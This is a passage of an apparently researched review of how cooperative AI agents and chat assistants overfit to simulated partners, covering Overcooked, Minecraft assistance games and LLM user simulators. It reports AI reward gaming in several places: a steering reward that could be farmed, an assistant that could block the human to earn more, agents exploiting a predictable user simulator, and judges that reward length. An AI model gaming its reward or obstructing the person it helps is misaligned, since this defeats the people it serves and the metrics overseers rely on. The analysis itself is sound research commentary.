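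Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. The version without shared weight did not detect the change and earned less in the second half than the full method. Their earlier paper, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), attributes this to a belief in the original partner's style that had become too strong to reverse. Both partners were simulated and the change was sudden and complete, so the experiment did not test adaptation to a person who gradually gets better at the game.

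The researchers also argue that, with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than its best response to the most similar training style. The mathematical guarantee behind this claim limits only how badly the agent predicts the partner's actions, not how many points the pair loses. A cluster might predict nearly all of a cook's movements and still be wrong about the one choice that requires a different response.

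TALENTS did well with people, although neither it nor the agents it was compared with had trained on human data. Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an ordinary best response to the population. Team scores were highest with TALENTS (p < .05 against each of the other two), and people rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the ordinary best response. Exclusions reduced the samples to about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings, judging by the reported degrees of freedom.

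TALENTS lost its advantage in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each cook depends on the other. The ordinary best response scored higher there with simulated partners, for example 78.5 to 56.6 with one training population. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent gets hardly any reward to learn from in this kitchen when its partner does little. They also say that TALENTS can only cope with new partners who behave much like those in training, and human recordings might help with this.

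Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an agent that switches between five or six "skills" in response to its partner. An extra reward keeps the skills different from one another. The training again used no human data. When paired with people in a 24-person study, the agent outscored a rival called HiPT in all five kitchens, including by 118 to 80 in Cramped Room. The paper reports no significance test for these scores. HiPT was also a fairly weak baseline. Fictitious Co-Play had scored higher than HiPT with a human proxy in every kitchen, but the study with people didn't include it.

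### Is steering a partner help?

The agents described so far adjust to their partners. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained one that also tries to change how the team plays. They first built a pool of simulated teams, with a bonus for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion within reach. Another network learned to recognise which of these teams a stretch of play resembled. The agent then trained with members of the pool and received a steering reward:

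$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m), \qquad r_t^{\text{steer}} = \max\left(Q_{t+\Delta} - Q_t,\; 0\right)$$

Here $p_t(m)$ is the estimated probability that the current play comes from team $m$, and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one team scores 0.2 and another 0.9. If the probability of the better team rises from 0.3 to 0.6 within $\Delta$ steps, $Q$ rises from 0.41 to 0.62 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.21.

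An agent isn't penalized when $Q$ falls, so it could in principle let $Q$ fall and collect the bonus again when it rises. Sheng and Paleja don't report this happening, and the ordinary reward for soup discourages it.

Thirty people tested the steering agent. Ten played alone with it, and the other 20 played in pairs, with the agent as a third cook. The study compared it with a maximum-entropy agent and a GAMMA agent in three kitchens, separately for individuals and pairs, and four of the 12 comparisons were significant. In Pipeline, where cooks have to pass ingredients along a chain, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251.4 points, against 217.0 with the maximum-entropy agent (p = .039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = .0039). In Forced Coordination, pairs scored 479.1 points with the steering agent, against 435.1 with the maximum-entropy agent and 423.0 with GAMMA (p = .035 for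 both).

The gains came in two demanding settings, but the samples were too small to rule out gains elsewhere. No agent used human data, so the study compares steering with variety and doesn't show what human recordings would add. Its tests with people also don't separate the effect of the steering reward from the effects of the other changes.

In Overcooked, everyone knows that the aim is to deliver soup, so an agent that draws a person out of a slow routine by passing onions over the counter helps them do that. But the steering reward contains only the team's score, so it would equally reward moving someone who wants to practise every job into a faster arrangement where they only carry plates. Without information about what the person wants, the assistant can't determine which teams should get a high $S(m)$. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the pool may lack the kinds of cooperation people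 would prefer. Their participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

Steering can also hide partner overfitting. An agent that works well only with certain partners can raise its score by getting people to behave like those partners, so a high score shows that the agent and person work well together but not which of them adapted. Something similar happened in the study by Carroll and colleagues, where people learned to step out of the way of self-play agents, even though those agents had no reward for steering.

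The effect may not last either. Each person in this study played only three games with each agent, and Sagheb and colleagues found that robots with a fixed way of influencing people lost their influence over repeated interactions. A longer study could let people switch the steering off once they had seen what it does, and record how many did.

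## What happens when the assistant must also work out what the person wants?

An assistant that doesn't know the goal uses its human model both to predict what the person will do next and to infer what they want. If the model is wrong, the assistant may work efficiently towards something the person doesn't want. In the building game Minecraft, an assistant trained with a good human model was moderately helpful to real people, but only 16 people tested it.

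### A cook who wants tomato soup

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues built an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup. A soup made from three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, while a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup earns more overall, though a person may still prefer to cook tomatoes.

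The researchers first trained an agent with Fictitious Co-Play. Its self-play partners had learned to maximise the same score, so they all cooked onion soup. The new agent therefore fetched only onions. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

An assistant that reasoned perfectly could make the same mistake after the same training. Suppose it starts with a probability $p(\theta)$ for each goal and updates it as it watches the person:

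$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\pi_H(a^H_k \mid s_k,\theta)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and the product is the probability that the human model would have acted this way if its goal were $\theta$. If no simulated partner in training had the goal of making tomato soup, that goal starts with a probability of zero and stays there, however many tomatoes the person uses. The Overcooked agent is a neural network that doesn't do this calculation, but it also had no practice in responding to a partner who uses tomatoes.

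### Partners with hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives training partners preferences of their own. It trains agents in pairs. One agent maximises the game's score, while its partner maximises a hidden reward:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=w\cdot\phi(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The vector $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w$ holds a randomly chosen weight for each event. In the tomato kitchen, for example, putting a tomato in a pot could be worth −10, 0 or 10 to the partner, and delivering a soup could be worth −10 or 0. Some partners therefore seek out tomatoes, while others avoid serving anything.

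For each kitchen, the researchers trained 36 partners with hidden rewards and kept 18 whose event counts differed strongly. They added 18 partners trained to get a high score, then trained the final agent with the resulting pool of 36. Discarding similar partners helped. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agent averaged 107 points with a human proxy, compared with 84 when the pool included all the partners with hidden rewards.

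Yu and colleagues prove that hidden rewards can in principle produce any fixed style of play. They start from the behaviour and construct a reward that makes the person's more frequent actions more valuable. Part of this reward can be chosen freely, so many different rewards explain the same behaviour. This is convenient for generating partners, but it means that an assistant can't identify a person's goal from their behaviour without further assumptions. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent.

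In practice, the method needs a designer who knows which preferences to expect. The hidden rewards in the tomato kitchen used a hand-written list of 11 features, several of them about tomatoes. During training, the final agent also received bonuses for helping to finish a tomato soup and a penalty for starting one. The bonuses and penalty were still at half strength when training ended. The rival agents had the same bonuses but little opportunity to earn them, because their partners cooked onions.

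The final agent learns to maximise the game's score rather than to satisfy the hidden reward of its partner, who wants something else. For tomato soup the two aims agree, because a finished tomato soup is worth 20 points. But with a partner who likes leaving plates on the counter, the agent learns to deliver soup in spite of the plates. It is a separate question whether the original agent had the wrong goal or just didn't know how to respond to tomatoes.

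### What 60 volunteers found

With a simulated cook who only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 points, while the three rival agents scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier tests had disliked partners much faster than themselves.

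In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot an average of 1.41 times per game. The other agents never did this. The new agent added a wrong ingredient to a pot containing tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. Participants commonly agreed that the new agent was the best partner in this kitchen.

People scored no higher with it, though. Averaged over the two starting positions, they scored 319 points with it, 336 with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, and 328 and 322 with the other two. Scores varied so much from game to game that these differences may be due to chance.

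Part of the explanation for this result is that the new agent made at most 0.2 fewer wrong placements per game than its rivals. Even if each one had spoiled a whole soup, the difference would be only 4 points, plus the time needed to clear the pot. People were also told to score highly, which encouraged them to cook onions whatever they would have preferred. Yu and colleagues therefore treat people's feedback as the more fundamental measure, which seems right for an agent that is supposed to accommodate preferences.

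The score did improve in two other kitchens. In Counter Circuit, people averaged 157 points with the new agent and 136 with the best rival. In Many Orders, a new kitchen with three pots and three kinds of soup, they averaged 383 and 324. Counter Circuit has only onion soup, so a preference for tomatoes can't explain the gain there. The new agent passed onions over the counter more often. It may have learned this from partners that liked picking up onions but not cooking them, since those partners had to put the onions down somewhere.

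### A house the assistant cannot see

With only two basic soups, a designer can make sure that the training partners cover both. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a Minecraft game with far too many goals to list. In it, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each place in it can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. The researchers used houses designed by people and kept some out of training for the tests.

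The assistant can sometimes help without knowing the whole design. For example, it can dig the foundation once the person has marked the outline, but it needs much more specific information to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their simulated human was a model trained to imitate recorded players. Working alone, it took 200 actions to place and break blocks, and completed 71 per cent of the house. With the best PPO assistant, it took 191 of these actions, and the assistant contributed only 7 per cent of the house.

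The assistant gains 1 point for a correct block and loses 1 point for a wrong one, so placing a block that is correct with probability $p$ earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Early in training, the assistant can't read the human's actions well enough to be that confident. Most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The reward is also noisy because it includes points for whatever the human does.

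The researchers reduced this noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then get more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. With the shared reward, it has no such incentive.

### Separating the two predictions

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO performed poorly because it had to learn what the human wanted and how to help at the same time. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these problems. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. That search requires the result and reward of every move, but in an assistance game the result also depends on the human's next action, and the reward depends on the human's hidden goal.

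AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs. One predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the human's next action. The third suggests actions for the assistant, and the fourth estimates the total future reward. All four use the history of the game.

Before acting, the assistant simulates many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

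$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average return found so far for that action after history $h$, $\pi$ is the network's suggestion, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action. The second term, weighted by $c$, favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction, uses the game's rules to find the next state, and estimates the reward:

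$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of each goal, and $h'$ is the history including the two new actions. The program doesn't have to go through $10^{400}$ houses, because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs at its location. If the network gives stone a probability of 70 per cent at a location, placing a stone block there has an expected reward of 0.4.

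When the search reaches a history it hasn't tried before, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses this estimate to update the values of the earlier actions. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often. During training, the network learns to suggest the actions the search favours and to predict the human's actions and the finished house. The finished house is available to the training program but hidden from the assistant.

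With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the human's work from 200 actions to 158 and built 27 per cent of the house itself. The pair completed 80 per cent of the house, compared with 71 per cent for the human alone. The trained assistant did equally well with the search turned off, so the search was useful mainly for training. In a smaller comparison, an assistant without memory contributed nothing useful to the house.

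Both predictions depend on how the simulated human behaves. For example, if it always outlines a foundation before digging, the network could predict the wrong house when a person works in a different order, and the search would then plan for that house.

### Eight simulated builders

To find a better human model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They trained two to build as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on 18 recorded games from five people. In half of these games, people built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One clone was trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games, and one on all 18. The last three models used piKL, each combining planning with a different clone's predictions of human behaviour.

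The table compares their prediction errors and building speeds. A lower error is better, and the speeds are for building alone.

| Human model | Error, people alone | Error, people with a helper | House finished after 5 min | After 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% |
| Clone, games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% |
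| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% |
| piKL, games with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took. With the usual natural logarithm, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent, and 6.85 to about 1 in 900. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 possible actions would give an error of 9.9, so the PPO builder predicted people's actions worse than chance. It must often have given nearly all the probability to actions that people didn't take.

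The clones predicted people best but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the best clone had finished 41 per cent of the house, compared with 80 per cent for people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate over a game. Adding planning raised the figure to 75 per cent and made the predictions only slightly worse.

The researchers chose the planning strength partly because it gave a realistic speed, so the close match doesn't independently confirm that the model is right. The piKL builder had finished 82 per cent after ten minutes with one setting, but only 65 per cent with another.

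People may also build differently when someone is helping them. The clone trained on games with a helper predicted such games slightly better than the clone trained on people building alone. The clone trained on both kinds of game predicted them best, probably because it had twice as much data.

### Which assistants still helped a different builder?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight, playing 100 games per combination. This directly tests whether an assistant depends on its training partner. The table shows their figures for how many blocks four of the simulated builders placed or broke, and the median across all eight.

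| Assistant's training partner | PPO builder | AlphaZero builder | Clone, all games | piKL, all games | Median of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 389 | 519 | 200 | 250 | 241 |
| PPO | 401 | 368 | 191 | 230 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 434 | 346 | 192 | 215 | 212 |
| Clone, games alone | 537 | 462 | 164 | 208 | 204 |
| Clone, games with a helper | 507 | 358 | 163 | 204 | 190 |
| Clone, all games | 529 | 357 | 166 | 204 | 201 |
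| piKL, games alone | 444 | 319 | 171 | 192 | 181 |
| piKL, games with a helper | 429 | 316 | 166 | 187 | 176 |
| piKL, all games | 450 | 352 | 159 | 183 | 182 |

The assistants trained with the two efficient builders transferred worst to a new partner. When paired with the piKL builder based on all games, the assistant trained with the PPO builder saved 20 actions and the one trained with the AlphaZero builder saved 35. An assistant trained with the piKL builder itself saved 67, so the other two each saved over 30 fewer actions than was possible with this partner. All three assistants were tested with the same builder, so the builder's own skill can't explain the gap, and this is partner overfitting in the strict sense.

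Assistants trained with clones transferred better to other builders, but still missed some of the possible savings. The one trained with the clone of all games saved the piKL builder 46 actions. The assistant trained with the piKL builder transferred to the clone with almost no loss. The clone took 159 actions with it, compared with 166 with the assistant trained with the clone, although the pair finished slightly less of the house (78 against 80 per cent).

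The most accurate human model didn't produce the most useful assistant. This may be because a human model that builds at a realistic speed prepares an assistant better for later stages of construction, which a slow clone seldom reaches, but the experiment doesn't test this. The differences between the three piKL-trained assistants are too small to rank them with much confidence.

The number of actions can also be misleading, because a builder takes fewer actions if it leaves the house unfinished. With the AlphaZero-trained assistant, the piKL builder based on games alone took 209 actions instead of 237, but the completed share of the house also fell from 82 to 77 per cent. The assistant trained with that builder reduced the number of actions to 181 and raised completion to 87 per cent.

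None of the assistants saved the PPO builder any work, including the one trained with it. The clone-trained assistants increased the builder's actions from 389 to more than 500, perhaps because they misread its unfamiliar way of building and it had to undo their mistakes. The builder also left an assistant little to do, because it finished 79 per cent of a house in the first three minutes.

The good results among the clones and piKL builders are limited evidence that an assistant would do well with other people. All six models came from the same 18 games, and each piKL builder used one of the clones. An assistant could learn habits specific to the five people in those games and still do well with all six models.

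These tests also don't separate the two uses of the human model. An assistant may have failed because it misread the goal or because it couldn't coordinate with the other builder. Showing it the blueprint would help separate these causes, since any remaining loss would have to come from poor coordination. Misreading the goal seems more likely to be the main problem, because the builders have plenty of room and don't have to pass materials to each other.

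### Sixteen people and a human helper

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL builder based on all games. They compared it with an assistant that learned first to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated games and then to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings.

Each of the 16 participants received a different house and built it five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with each of the two programs, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper was which, and none of the helpers had seen the house before.

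| Helper | Simulated human's actions | People's helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Assistant trained by imitation | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | 4.0 |

In simulation, AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by 27 per cent and raised the share of the house completed from 90 to 93 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues report that real people also took significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided p < .05), but they show the size of the reduction only in a chart. A reduction barely above zero could meet that significance threshold, so the result doesn't establish that people saved as much work as the simulated human did.

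The ratings show a clearer difference, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of 2.7 to 3.5 for AssistanceZero and 1.4 to 2.0 for the imitation-trained assistant. Sixteen participants are enough to detect a difference this large. Each participant tried both assistants, which removes some of the variation between people, and varying the order prevented practice from consistently favouring either one.

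The comparison is still limited, because the imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline. It saved even the simulated human only 4 actions, so its poor rating doesn't suggest that it overfitted to a training partner. It also learned to imitate the helper from only about nine games, so the study doesn't show how AssistanceZero would compare with an assistant trained on many more examples of human help.

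The expert's higher rating shows that better help was possible without seeing the blueprint. But it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to partner overfitting, since AssistanceZero may also predict houses poorly or plan badly with any partner. Pairing the expert with the simulated human would help separate these causes. If the expert's advantage over AssistanceZero were much smaller there than with real people, partner overfitting would be a likely reason for the difference. There was also only one expert, and another might have been more or less helpful.

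People never tried the assistants trained with the other seven human models, so piKL's advantage over cloning has been shown only with simulated builders. A study could test whether it holds with people by giving each participant two otherwise identical assistants, one trained with a clone and one with a piKL builder.

The study suggests that people could correct the assistant's misunderstandings. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an example in which the assistant built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the rest. Participants were impressed by the assistant's ability to respond to corrections. Correction also makes errors in the human model less harmful, because a wrong guess about the walls can be reversed, whereas an onion in a pot of tomatoes spoils the soup.

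Participants worked from a transparent blueprint that did not change during the game. This let the researchers measure progress exactly, but the study did not cover people who change their minds or are still deciding what to build.

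## Do language-model assistants overfit to simulated users?

Training with a simulated user can greatly raise a chat assistant's score without making people like it any better. The best evidence comes from a 2026 study in which 283 people compared assistants trained with different simulators. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user did no better than the untrained one, while an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real conversations did somewhat better. Other 2026 experiments support the same conclusion, but they tested the trained agents only with other simulators.

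### A conversation as a training game

At the start of each training conversation, the user simulator receives an intent $z$ that the assistant can't see, such as making a letter more concise. The simulator writes the first message, and the two take turns replying until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a limit.

The finished conversation $\tau$ then earns a reward $R(z,\tau)$. For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from a judge, another language model that sees the intent and rates how well the assistant helped. For tasks with a definite result, a program can check the outcome instead, for example by comparing a shop's database with the state it should be in. Training looks for the assistant policy $\pi$ that maximises

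$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,u)}\left[R(z,\tau)\right]$$

where $u$ is the simulator. As in an assistance game with a fixed human policy, the user has become part of how the world reacts.

A common way to update the assistant is a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. It runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

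$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the assistant's words more likely where $A_i$ is positive and less likely where it is negative. If five conversations score 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the assistant becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the last and less likely to repeat what it did in the first. The update is the same whether the 8 reflects better help or just a simulator that responded generously to an odd question.

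Both kinds of reward can also be wrong. A judge may score long answers higher, and the assistant can learn to write them. A database check doesn't have this bias, but its result can differ from the customer's judgement. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

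### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, and 1.0 per cent were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. Simulators also gave too much information at once. A simulated customer often opened with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a person would typically just ask for help with a return. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, put an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, into each message, while people gave 2.6.

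When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent, saying things like "This is ridiculous". Simulators were more likely to try another approach politely. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of messages and people in 8.4 per cent. These figures come from matching word patterns across whole conversations, so they don't show how anyone reacted to a particular mistake. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. An agent trained with such simulated customers gets little practice in drawing out missing details or dealing with annoyed people.

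### Four simulators, four assistants

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter in training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained several copies of a small language-model assistant with 3 billion parameters, varying only the simulator. All four simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

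Three of the simulated users were role-players, meaning models given written instructions to act as a user. The basic role-player wrote all of the user's messages and was already instructed to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. The second took its opening message from a real conversation and wrote only the later ones. The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

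For the fourth simulator, Suh and colleagues applied behaviour cloning to language by fine-tuning the model on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The simulator also learned when people end a conversation, whereas the role-players almost never ended one. Like the cloned cooks in Overcooked, it sometimes got stuck, repeating its previous message. When it did, the researchers drew a new message with more randomness.

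Suh and colleagues trained each assistant on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five user messages. Two judge models scored them from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each assistant wrote the next answer in a conversation, and three other judge models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements.

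| Training simulator | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant, and the simulators ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size. Its advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, but there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. The researchers suggest that those tasks depend mainly on whether the assistant can find the right answer, which practice with users does little to improve.

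The table also shows that fine-tuning the simulator accounts for only part of the gain. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player. Of these points, 3.0 come from using real opening messages, 1.1 from adding personas, and the remaining 3.8 from learning the rest of the conversation from people.

### What 283 people preferred

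The participants were recruited online, and each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They first chose a topic and answered questions about it, so that they had a real intention of their own. Each person then saw answers from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen answer for at least five rounds.

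People compared three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

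Suh and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole conversations, so several choices by one person don't count as independent evidence. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. Participants found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough, but often stiff and full of bullet points.

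The assistant trained with the basic role-player had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 when tested with that role-player, but people noticed none of this gain. The judges that awarded the points may be part of the reason, because they could have rewarded things people don't value. But both trained assistants had learned from the same judges, so the judges alone can't explain why people preferred one to the other. The two assistants scored almost the same with the basic role-player, 88.5 and 88.7, so a developer who tested them only with it would have had no reason to prefer either.

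This is good evidence of partner overfitting, but it doesn't show which feature of the simulator matters. The basic role-player wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones, so either the openings or the later replies could have made the difference. People never tried the assistants trained with the two better role-players, so the evidence that fine-tuning beats those role-players comes only from the benchmark.

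The set-up also makes it hard to judge how well either assistant manages a whole conversation, because each had to continue from a history that the other had partly written. All the tasks involved writing, where the simulator seems to matter most, judging by the benchmark, so the effect may be smaller for other requests. It may also differ for much larger assistants.

### Does a more capable model make a better user?

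Suh and colleagues next tried stronger underlying models for the role-player with personas. Assistants trained with this role-player had met 57.7 per cent of the WildBench requirements before the change. They met 57.5 per cent with a newer 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent. Training with the smallest fine-tuned simulator therefore worked at least about as well as training with the largest role-player.

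The researchers' results are less clear-cut than their conclusions that scaling up a role-player brings no significant gain and that the two kinds of simulator differ fundamentally in how they benefit from size. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player won 53.3 per cent of comparisons against the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter role-player (interval 50.6 to 56.0 per cent, which just excludes a tie). For fine-tuned simulators, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 56.8 per cent (interval 54.0 to 59.6). Size probably helps fine-tuned simulators more, but the two intervals overlap.

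Better instructions aren't a reliable remedy either. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled people overall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, they wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had measured. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

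Fine-tuning a simulator on human conversations can fail too. UserLM-8B was also trained on chats from WildChat users, but it scored 62.0 as a simulated customer in τ-bench, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. A simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and flights, and a model learns little about doing that from open-ended chats. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle with such tasks for the same reason. A developer probably needs recordings of people doing the kind of task the assistant will help with.

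### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One simulator, which none of the assistants had trained with, was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100. Some simulated users are harder to please than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

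| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored about the same as the best assistant with a familiar simulated user, but 9.8 points lower with the new fine-tuned simulator. In a related comparison that tracked scores through the conversation, an assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind in longer conversations when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the gap hardly changed when its own role-player did. This pattern is expected from the general argument about compounding errors.

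These tests ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but they exaggerated the benefit of training. With the new simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player still scored 11.9 points more than the untrained one, while people had no preference between the two. One likely reason is that the judges used in training also scored these tests, so an assistant could keep any points it had gained by learning what those judges score highly.

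### When the training score keeps rising

Checking outcomes directly removes the need for a judge. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents with a reward based on how close they brought a database to its correct final state. It looked for "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns to exploit a simulator's predictable replies.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature $T$, the model chooses a word with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the word's probability at a temperature of 1.0. A word that is three times as likely as another at 1.0 is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as likely at 0.1. The low-temperature user therefore answers the same message in nearly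 the same way every time.

With this predictable user, the training reward rose faster and reached a higher level. The agent also kept its high score on separate test tasks, as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on the shop tasks rose for about the first 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at the higher temperature received less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

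The agent and tasks were the same in both tests, so the change of user must have caused the fall. There was no judge to flatter, so flattery can't explain it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the simulator. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of score curves, which don't show what the agent said.

No people took part, and GPT-4.1 may behave much like DeepSeek, so the drop with real customers could be larger or smaller. The remedy, a higher temperature, makes a simulator more varied without using any human data. At least in this test, then, some of the protection came from variety alone, a possibility that the Overcooked experiments with cloned partners had left open.

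The same caution applies to the paper's main result. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's success on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, from 40.7 to 79.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user both in training and in this test, while several of the rival agents were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user. The higher temperature used in training makes the agent less likely to fail badly with other users, but some of the gain may still depend on testing it with the same simulated user it trained with.

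### A simulator built to be difficult

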